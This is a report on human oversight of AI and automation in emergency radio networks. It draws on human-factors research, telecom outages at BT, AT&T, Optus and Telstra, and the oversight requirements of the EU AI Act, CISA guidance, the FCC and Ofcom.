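In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate. The operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. But people can't attend closely for long to a display on which almost nothing happens. When they take over, they perform badly because they are out of practice and, not having been controlling the process, have little feel for its current state. Bainbridge noted that manual plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get that feel, whereas the engineer at the fire has 15 minutes for the entire diagnosis.

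A better AI also gives the engineer less practice. Suppose a fire service has four large fires a year, an engineer has to take over from the AI at one in ten of them, and five engineers share the duty. Each engineer then takes over once every 12.5 years on average. If the AI improves and fails at only one fire in a hundred, that becomes once every 125 years. Most engineers would retire without a real takeover, and anyone who did have to take over would be a beginner. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

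Norman Mackworth measured the loss of vigilance in the 1940s, with radar operators in mind. Participants watched a pointer step round a blank clock face for two hours and reported its occasional double steps. They missed about 16% of these in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and did no better after that.

People with plenty to do can also rely on automation too much. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants handled several tasks in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. Participants caught about 33% of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability alternated between high and low. The engineer at the command post has other duties and an AI that usually works, so their situation is closer to that of the participants whose system had constant reliability.

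Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris tested how automation affects it by giving people car navigation problems and a computer system that helped them choose a route. They compared five levels of help, from none to full automation. At the three middle levels, the system gave advice, acted once the person agreed, or acted unless the person objected, much like the approval and veto designs for radio. Then the system failed and participants had to decide alone. Those who had used full automation took longer to decide than those who had always worked without help. They had perceived the basic facts about as well as that group but understood them less. The loss was smaller at levels that kept people involved in the decisions. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to people passively watching the problem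 being solved instead of actively working on it.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 such experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but it worsened situation awareness and performance after a failure. These losses were most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. For radio, this suggests that an engineer who chooses channels using an AI's map of interference will cope better with a failure than one who watches the AI choose. However, routine service will be slower and probably worse when the engineer chooses.

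Some skills fade faster than others. In a study published in 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that cockpit computers normally did for them, such as tracking the aircraft's position, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Similarly, a radio engineer may remember how to enter a new channel plan but struggle to work out which plan is needed.

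A more recent study in medicine, published by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025, examined 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. The comparison covered only the three months before and the three months after the introduction, so any loss of skill would have been fast for experienced specialists.

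### Takeover times in automated driving

Researchers have timed takeovers more often in driving than in almost any other field. In 2019 Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies, mostly of driving simulators, in which an automated car handed control to its driver. Drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to first respond, though averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. They responded faster when the situation was urgent, when the request came with a sound or vibration, and when they had already taken over in the same experiment. Holding a phone or tablet slowed them down.

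In a simulator study that Merat and colleagues published in 2014, drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after resuming control. That is more than ten times as long as drivers took to make a first response, though the two figures come from different experiments. In the fire example, acknowledging the alert corresponds to the driver's first response, so a quick acknowledgement shows very little about how soon reception in the valley will recover.

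Taking over is also easier for drivers in some ways, because they are already in the seat, can usually see the hazard and know the controls. The engineer has to find a screen, work out which crew is in trouble and decide which of several causes to address. Driving research is therefore useful for identifying what speeds people up or slows them down, but its times in seconds are almost no use for estimating how long a takeover would take on a radio network.

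### Supervising AI agents

*Keeping an Eye on AI* describes three increasingly demanding things that effective oversight can mean: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that they perform better together than either does alone. Even taking over requires enough situation awareness to transfer control safely, and an engineer called away from another job by an alarm starts with almost none.

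*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* extends Bainbridge's argument to agents built on large language models. People who must approve one step after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading what they approve. The paper also cites research on experienced programmers who took shortcuts when supervising coding agents, assuming that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. A radio engineer could make the same mistake by approving a sensible-looking channel plan without checking the settings that the agent then sends. This position paper draws on other studies and users' own accounts, and does not measure how experts perform when they take over.

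Usage data in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) complicates this account. New users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced approval with supervision rather than stopped paying attention. The figures do not show how many errors either group missed. Bad edits to code can also usually be undone, unlike a warning that a fire crew misses.

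### Emergency-call failures at BT, AT&T and Optus

Three telephone failures show how professional staff and backup arrangements perform in real emergencies. The failures began with faulty configurations or maintenance work and did not involve AI that manages spectrum. In each case the operator had trained engineers and some form of protection in place.

| | BT, UK, June 2023 | AT&T, US, February 2024 | Optus, Australia, September 2025 |
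|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | 69 minutes at most | part of the 2 hours below | 12 hours 57 minutes |
| Time to diagnose | cause unknown when staff tried the backup | part of the 2 hours below | 65 minutes |
| Time to restore | 77 minutes to get the backup working, then 8 hours to normal service | about 2 hours to reverse the change, then about 10 more to full service | 14 minutes |
| Total | 10 hours 32 minutes | over 12 hours | 14 hours 16 minutes |
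| Failed emergency calls | nearly 14,000 attempts | more than 25,000 | 455 |

The Optus times come from the company's own timeline, reproduced in EFTM's *Optus grilled by Senators over Triple Zero outage* (2025). Here, "noticing" is the moment when an ambulance service told Optus that emergency calls were failing, and "diagnosing" is the time from then until Optus asked for the change to be reversed. By this measure, 91% of the outage had passed before the people who could fix it knew about the failed calls, so instant diagnosis and repair would have saved only 79 minutes.

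The first emergency call failed at 12.18 am, and Nokia opened a ticket two minutes later. Optus opened its own at 12.47. Information Age's *Behind the scenes of the Optus Triple Zero outage* explains that the automated emails behind the Optus ticket showed more failed calls than usual but did not identify them as emergency calls. From 10.13 am, at least five customers told a call centre that they could not get through. Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* reports that staff there looked for a fault in the caller's phone or the nearby network because nobody had told them of an outage. Information Age's *Deadly wrong Optus grilled over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports that the chief executive later conceded that Optus had not detected the failure on its own.

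Optus then had trouble working out who the outage had harmed. Nokia searched its records that afternoon and found no failed emergency calls, because the calls had never reached the equipment that records them. Optus first told its executives that 10 calls had failed, raised the figure to 100 that evening, and by the next day was checking on more than 600 people. It later settled on 455. In July the regulator began a court case alleging breaches on 1,005 occasions (ACMA, 2026). The engineer at the fire should likewise not take a lack of failure reports as evidence that the service is working.

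Restoring ordinary traffic is poor evidence that emergency traffic works, as a 12-hour outage at Telstra, Australia's largest mobile operator, showed on 8 July 2026. The outage began at 2.50 am, nearly an hour earlier than the company believed at the time, according to Michael West Media's *Lack of oversight, expertise drove major Telstra outage*. Engineers had fixed the main fault by the afternoon. But Critical Comms' *Telstra outage sparks call for enforceable reliability standards* reports that a related fault, which needed its own fix, kept affecting some emergency calls until late the next morning.

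Ofcom's *BT fined £17.5m for 999 call-handling failures* (2024) describes how a configuration error at BT, which answers all of Britain's 999 calls, began to disconnect calls and log operators out at 6.24 am. Staff could not find the cause, so they tried to switch to a disaster-recovery system. The instructions were poorly documented and the team didn't know the procedure. The first attempt failed, and a fault that had affected some calls became a total outage. It took 77 minutes to get the backup working.

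Trying the backup was still a reasonable decision. Once it worked, it carried calls for the eight hours that BT needed to restore normal service, although it struggled with the demand. The UK government's *Public Emergency Call Service disruption, Sunday 25 June 2023* (2024) adds that the backup could not pass on callers' locations automatically, so control-room staff had to ask for them, which lengthened every call. It counts 9,641 callers who never got through, while Ofcom counts 12,392 callers with at least one failed attempt. The outage was the first nationwide loss of 999 since the service began in 1937, so no one on the team could have learned the procedure from a previous emergency. When people have to activate a fallback, they need to have practised doing it.

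The emergency services were also slow to hear about the problem. The government review found that ministers' departments learned of it from third parties before BT formally told them. A minister told Parliament that the report came at 9.20 am (Hansard, 2023). The total outage had ended half an hour earlier.

AT&T's outage shows how long recovery can take after engineers correct the original mistake. The FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) says that an employee added a misconfigured piece of equipment to the network at 2.42 am. Three minutes later the network's automatic protection disconnected every device on it nationwide, including those of firefighters and police on FirstNet. Engineers reversed the change in about two hours, but more than 125 million devices then tried to register at once and overwhelmed the systems that admit them. Registrations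 did not return to normal until 12.30 pm, and some 911 calls kept failing through the afternoon.

AT&T's engineers usefully prioritised the most important calls by restoring FirstNet first, and its infrastructure was working again by 5 am. The company did not begin to notify FirstNet customers until 5.53, by which time most of them could have found that their radios worked. At the fire, the engineer could avoid a small version of the registration jam by reconnecting handsets in groups, starting with the crews in most danger.

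Both AT&T and Nokia required colleagues to check a change in advance. AT&T's employees skipped the check. At Nokia, three engineers reviewed the procedure and none noticed that it left out the step of rerouting calls, according to Surfing Complexity. Fifteen earlier firewall upgrades in the same programme had gone well, which may have made the sixteenth look routine.

### Finding interference: Denver and Dallas in 2022

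Diagnosis can take far longer when the cause is someone else's transmitter. GPS satellite signals are extremely weak at ground level, so a small transmitter on the same frequency can drown them out over a wide area. In January 2022, interference disrupted GPS around Denver's main airport for 33.5 hours. US officials traced it to a transmitter that was interfering unintentionally. That October, GPS became unreliable around Dallas-Fort Worth, and the aviation authority rerouted flights and temporarily closed a runway. The disruption lasted into a second day and then stopped, and nobody has publicly identified the source.

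Neither the Denver nor the Dallas case involved a handover from an AI. Pilots reported the interference, and specialists with legal powers and direction-finding equipment were responsible for it from the start. The Denver disruption still lasted 134 times as long as the 15 minutes that the fire budget allows for diagnosis. That includes the time taken to switch the transmitter off, so the search took at most that long. The Dallas search time is unknown because investigators never publicly identified a source.

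Aircraft kept flying because they had other ways to navigate, such as ground beacons and inertial systems. Likewise, if a brief power test points to an unknown transmitter, the engineer at the fire should give the crews a clean channel before searching for the source. The search can then take days without delaying them.

### When human intervention helps

In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Most of these experiments tested decisions on separate cases, which is different from taking over a running network.

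To see why this happens, suppose an engineer reviews the AI's settings, corrects 80% of the bad ones and wrongly changes 10% of the good ones.

| Share of AI settings that are bad | Right if the AI acts alone | Right after the engineer's review |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 89.5% |
| 11% | 89% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 85% |

When the AI is nearly always right, an engineer who reviews its settings has more chances to spoil a good one than to fix a bad one. The engineer is much more helpful after the AI's performance has collapsed. This is the best argument for the takeover proposal, which calls the expert only when the AI is probably failing. The proposal depends on a reliable trigger and on the expert's skills. If an engineer who lacks practice corrects only half of the bad settings and spoils a fifth of the good ones, the review does more harm than good unless more than about 29% of the AI's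 settings are bad.

The people who stepped in during the telephone failures did well in some cases and badly in others. At Optus, reversing the change took 14 minutes and worked the first time. In Britain, control-room staff phoned back callers whom the fault had cut off. BT's first attempt at the backup went badly, as did the Nokia engineer's decision to isolate the firewall as a precaution. Optus had also shortened a timer for emergency calls from 600 seconds to 10 so that certain phones could retry sooner after a failure. Surfing Complexity lists that earlier fix among the contributors to the 2025 outage, and Optus has since put the timer back to 600 seconds.

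The successful interventions were mostly simple and reversible, and they used a known good state or a direct line to the person in trouble. The harmful ones involved steps staff had rarely or never taken. Manual work can also fail. When Telstra's emergency-call software failed for 90 minutes in March 2024, operators transferred calls by hand, and 148 transfers failed. iTnews' *Telstra explains why Triple Zero transfers failed* reports that the company had stored the wrong backup number for eight emergency services. One man died of a cardiac arrest. An operator following the right procedure could not have known the number was wrong, but a test call the week before would have revealed it.

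### Which remedies have measured benefits

Several remedies have worked in experiments, though none of these experiments involved radio engineers.

The driving meta-analysis found that people took over faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. In a 2008 laboratory study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, participants ran a simulated life-support system with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, although some participants still followed a wrong one. Drills for radio should therefore include cases in which the AI, or the software that explains it, gives a wrong answer with high confidence. They should also start with an unannounced alert, before anyone is at their screen, because getting people there is the slowest part.

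Written plans are a weak substitute for a trained team. The independent review of the Optus outage favoured a small trained team that can adapt to events over a large document covering each type of emergency. This is the reviewer's judgement rather than a measured result, but BT's experience with poorly documented instructions also supports it.

**Periodic manual operation.** In 1996 Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy reused their flight simulation and gave the engine gauges back to some participants for ten minutes in the middle of the session. Those participants then caught more of the automation's failures than participants who never got the task back. A network operator could let an engineer run a few cells by hand during quiet hours while the AI makes forecasts in the background. This would also record how the manual plan performs, which engineers need for comparing it with the AI. Service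 may be slightly worse during the practice, so it is best done on days when no crew depends on those cells.

**Planted test faults.** People miss rare things partly because they are rare. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. In follow-up work in 2007, short bursts of frequent targets with immediate feedback reduced misses in later searches for rare ones. Airport security similarly inserts images of fictional weapons into the X-rays that screeners see. For radio, software could show engineers a simulated failure and reveal the answer right after they respond.

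Planted faults carry a risk seen in the Optus case, where engineers dismissed a real alert because they knew work was under way. An engineer who sees several planted faults a week may likewise assume that the next alarm is another one. Each test should therefore require the same first response as a real alarm, such as calling the affected crew or a stand-in. Test settings must never reach live radios, and the software should cancel all tests as soon as a real incident begins.

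Mackworth found that people who alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests kept up their performance over two hours. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends rotating supervisors, but in a control room each change of watch loses useful time. If a new arrival needs the 15 to 30 minutes that Bainbridge described to get a feel for the system, at least half of a half-hour watch is gone before they are ready. Overlapping the watches, or letting the resting engineer do other work in the same room, would reduce this loss.

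Expert takeover also requires enough staff. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is the work of 4.8 engineers at 35 hours each, before holidays and illness. Keeping two engineers on duty so they can alternate takes almost ten. Newell and Rolfe report in *Telstra CEO reveals additional eight emergency calls were missed* that an external investigation into Telstra's July 2026 outage found "too few engineering staff and insufficient expertise" for the system that failed. The two engineers most involved in the software upgrade were on mandatory stand-down at the time. Rest rules are sensible, but they protect the service only if someone else on duty understands the system.

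**Fewer false alarms.** In 1995 Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true. If radio engineers behave similarly, they will respond to about one in eleven alarms from the detector in the earlier calculation, whose alarms were real 9% of the time. Requiring a second, independent detector to agree raised the share of real alarms to 90%, which would increase responses more than urging engineers to be alert.

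Engineers at Optus needed alerts that counted emergency calls separately and by region. Cutting the number of alarms would have achieved little, because the existing alerts were correct and two companies opened tickets within half an hour.

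## What laws and official guidance require of human oversight

Whether an operator must train its engineers and run drills depends on where its network is. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of some AI systems, but not yet of the kind used at the fire. British law requires operators to keep emergency calls working whatever technology they use. The American and international documents on AI in emergency communications and industrial control are non-binding advice.

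### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The Act divides responsibility for a high-risk AI system between the provider, which develops it, and the deployer, which uses it. At the fire, the provider would be the AI's supplier and the deployer the network operator.

Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

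- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure

For radio, the last item depends on what "safe" means. At the fire, neither freezing the second cell's power nor turning the cell off protects both crews. The supplier would have to define a safe state in advance, such as a tested channel plan, and update it as the crews move.

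The item on over-reliance is weaker than it may look, because an engineer can know about automation bias and still miss the AI's errors, as some participants did in the experiments on training with faulty aids.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. An engineer with other duties at the command post might have the competence and authority, but "support" arguably includes enough free time to do the job. Assigning authority is also difficult because only the emergency commander can accept a loss of coverage, so the operator would need an agreement with the fire service before the incident.

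Neither article sets a time limit for human intervention. Article 14 does require oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a regulator could object to a design in which nobody can react before harm occurs. The Act does, however, require providers to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it.

### When spectrum-managing AI would be high-risk

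These duties apply only to high-risk systems. The most relevant category, in Annex III of the Act, is AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical infrastructure. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists road traffic, electricity and "critical digital infrastructure" among the sectors covered. The Act's recitals define digital infrastructure by reference to another EU law, which lists providers of public electronic communications networks, so a mobile operator's network qualifies. A closed network reserved for emergency services may not qualify, although more lives may depend on it.

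It is harder to establish whether the AI is a safety component. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the consequences of a malfunction can make it one, even if safety is not its stated purpose. That favours including an AI that can cut off a fire crew's communications. But the Act's recitals describe safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect people or property and are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A radio network cannot run unless something sets its channels and transmit power, so a supplier could argue that an AI doing this is not a safety component. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the European Commission's draft guidelines as "a narrow gateway" to high-risk status.

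Applying these tests to the fire gives some odd results:

| Software | Likely status | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| AI that sets channels and power | disputed | its failure endangers crews, but the network needs this function to run |
| AI that monitors the service and triggers the fallback | probably high-risk | its purpose is to protect the crews |
| CUSUM detector with fixed settings | probably outside the Act | a fixed formula may not count as AI |
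| AI that flags signals for an engineer to examine | possibly exempt | it may only prepare for a person's decision |

The possible exemption in the last row comes from Article 6(3). Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains that an Annex III system is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A detector that misses the only sign of interference on a distress channel would have trouble meeting that test, even if its task is modest.

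An operator could thus combine an AI controller whose high-risk status is disputed with a simple statistical monitor and argue that neither is high-risk. The monitor may well be the better engineering choice, but Article 14 duties would then not apply to the safeguard as a whole.

AI can also be classed as high-risk through product law. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* includes the Radio Equipment Directive among the relevant laws, so AI built into a base station could qualify. The AI would have to be a safety component of a product, or the product itself, and the law would have to require an outside body to assess that product.

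The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) will not settle these arguments, because they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Later dates and missing standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that amendments postponing them took effect on 27 July. The rules now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

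McCann FitzGerald explains that the rules don't apply to an Annex III system in use before December 2027 unless its design changes significantly or a public authority uses it. Systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private operator that starts using an AI system in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without any duties under Article 14. Retraining makes this exemption uncertain, because someone will have to decide whether a retrained model's design has changed significantly.

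Suppliers also lack most of the technical standards meant to help them comply. Under the Act, a system that meets the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

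In the meantime, suppliers have to work out how to show that oversight is effective. The Act requires a supplier's technical documentation to assess the oversight measures that the system needs, but for critical infrastructure the supplier checks its own compliance, with no outside body involved. A careful supplier could time real engineers using the controls, but Article 14 does not expressly require a timed trial, so a less careful one could just describe the stop button and the training manual.

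### International guidance on operational technology

The official guidance closest to the British takeover proposal comes from the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, and seven partner agencies. It covers AI in operational technology, meaning computers that control physical processes such as dams, factories and traffic systems. Although it was not written for radio networks, it deals with the same problem of a live system that people cannot simply switch off.

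The agencies advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance and safety limits. They also want any process that uses AI to have a failsafe that reverts to conventional automation or manual control, and incident plans that cover how to bypass or replace the AI. The takeover proposal also acts when outputs fall below such limits, but it hands control to an expert. Reverting to conventional automation first suits radio better, because the engineer needs time to respond.

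They also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, both for safety and because the AI may cause delays. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and propose adding points at which a person intervenes, triggered by safety thresholds, other sensors or a change in the system's state. For near-real-time radio control, this works only if the software first moves to a safe setting.

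The agencies give a stricter warning about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology. An agent that turns "keep every crew connected, medics first" into a channel plan comes close to making such a decision, even if an engineer approves the plan.

The agencies' advice on training is more specific than the AI Act. Staff should keep the manual skills they need when the AI fails, know what to do if its output is wrong, and practise checking that output against other evidence, such as a temperature reading or their own senses. For a radio engineer, the equivalent check is a voice call to the crew. The agencies also advise operators to compare the expected number of false alarms with the base rate of true ones. The same calculation showed that only 9% of the earlier detector's alarms were real.

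The guidance gives less detail on whether the AI and its operator can together respond in time. It recommends testing the AI on separate equipment, then in more realistic conditions, before using it in production. These tests cover the AI and set no target for how quickly an operator should regain control. Both worked examples concern predictive maintenance, and one aims to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, which leaves the operator little need to take over quickly.

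### Advice to the FCC on public-safety networks

In the United States, the FCC asked one of its advisory bodies, the Communications Security, Reliability, and Interoperability Council (CSRIC), to consider sound practices for AI built for public safety, and to prevent harm to emergency networks. The request appears in *CSRIC IX Tasks and Working Groups, June 2024* (2024), which covers the council's ninth term. Its examples include 911 calls and public alerts but not spectrum management.

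A June 2025 report from the council's AI group focused on how attackers could use AI against communications networks, according to Communications Daily's *AI Emerging as a Top Priority for FCC and Broader Trump Administration* (2025). The council was scheduled to vote on a report on best practices for AI "Specifically Intended for Public Safety Network" at its final meeting on 24 March 2026 (FCC, 2026).

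The council works under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so its vote cannot create a legal duty. An operator that ignored a recommended practice would not break an FCC rule unless the FCC had made that practice a rule.

FCC rules already require operators to notify affected 911 centres within 30 minutes of discovering an outage that could affect emergency calls. In the 3.5 GHz band, they require coordinators to clear a channel for naval radar within 300 seconds. Neither rule requires anyone to show that an engineer can take over from an AI.

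### British duties and Ofcom's approach to AI

Ofcom has no separate approval process for AI in networks. In its strategic approach for 2026/27, Ofcom (2026) writes that it regulates outcomes for consumers and citizens, and that companies may deploy AI without its approval if they are confident they can do so responsibly. It is studying how operators use AI to predict faults and manage performance, and this work may lead to expectations in future resilience guidance.

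The document mentions human oversight of networks mainly in an annex on AI agents. Ofcom describes agents that could change network settings or reroute traffic in "well understood and repeatable scenarios", while people still oversee "higher-risk" interventions. It classes this as a potential future use and warns that errors could cascade through critical infrastructure. A fire that has destroyed several masts is neither well understood nor repeatable, so the temporary cells would presumably need human oversight. Ofcom does not define "higher-risk" or say what the supervisor must be able to do.

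The binding duties come from general telecoms law. Under the Communications Act 2003, providers of public networks must take appropriate and proportionate measures to reduce the risk of security compromises and prepare for them. A security compromise includes anything that compromises a network's availability, performance or functionality, so a bad AI decision that cuts off users can count as one even without a cyberattack. Under regulations made in 2022, the people responsible for security measures must be competent and have adequate resources, and providers must test their networks for risks.

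Ofcom's General Conditions also require providers of voice services to take all necessary measures to ensure uninterrupted access to emergency organisations. This protects a resident calling 999 but does not directly cover firefighters talking to each other on a ridge, whose service depends on the general duty and on the terms of their employer's contract with the operator.

Ofcom's 2024 resilience guidance comes closer than any other British text to requiring a fallback. It recommends automatic failover at key points in the network, so that traffic moves to other equipment when something breaks. It also recommends suitable processes, tools and training. The guidance is not law, but Ofcom can take it into account when deciding whether a provider has met its duties.

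Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million after the 2023 failure of the 999 emergency call service. BT had a backup and staff with the authority to use it, but Ofcom found that it lacked sufficient warning systems and adequate procedures for promptly assessing such an incident. British law can therefore penalise an operator whose staff have the authority to intervene but cannot do so in time, though in this case the penalty came a year after the outage.

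### Powers that nobody has to prove they can use

| | EU AI Act | Operational-technology guidance | UK telecoms duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | binding on high-risk systems, mostly from December 2027 | advice | binding now on public networks |
| Who can intervene | people whom the deployer assigns, with authority | operators and engineers | the provider decides |
| How quickly | no time limit | no time limit | no takeover time; emergency access must be uninterrupted |
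| Training | "necessary" competence and training | manual skills, checking outputs, responding to bad ones | competent people in charge of security measures |
| Proof | supplier's own assessment | tests of the AI | tests of the network; investigation after a failure |

The operator at the fire could meet the requirements in the EU column with a qualified engineer, written authority, a working stop button and a course on automation bias, and the crews could still wait 34 minutes for a fix. If the operator chose to follow the operational-technology guidance, the crews would be better off because a tested fallback would already be in place.

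Most existing deadlines start too late to help. The EU's two-day limit for reporting and the FCC's 30-minute limit for warning 911 centres both start when someone becomes aware of the problem. At Optus, that happened almost 13 hours into the outage. A limit on takeover time would have the same weakness unless it started when the service first got worse. Engineers can establish that time in a drill because they cause the fault themselves.

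The law should arguably not set a single time limit, because radio decisions take anything from a millisecond to several months. A limit suitable for a channel plan would be meaningless for a scheduler. The 300-second rule works because it covers only one task in one band. A regulator could instead require each operator to set a limit for each type of failure, justify it by the harm that delay would cause, and test it with the staff who would be on duty.

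Such a test is practical. The time budget for the fire gives engineers 14 minutes after the alert to start a fix while it can still help. If they met that limit in each of 59 unannounced drills, the operator could be 95% confident that they would meet it at least 95% of the time in similar conditions. At one drill a week, this would take a little over a year. But five engineers sharing the drills would do about 12 each, and 12 successes show only that one person's failure rate is probably below 22%. The operator would need to check individual results as well as the total, and repeat the drills when staff or software change.
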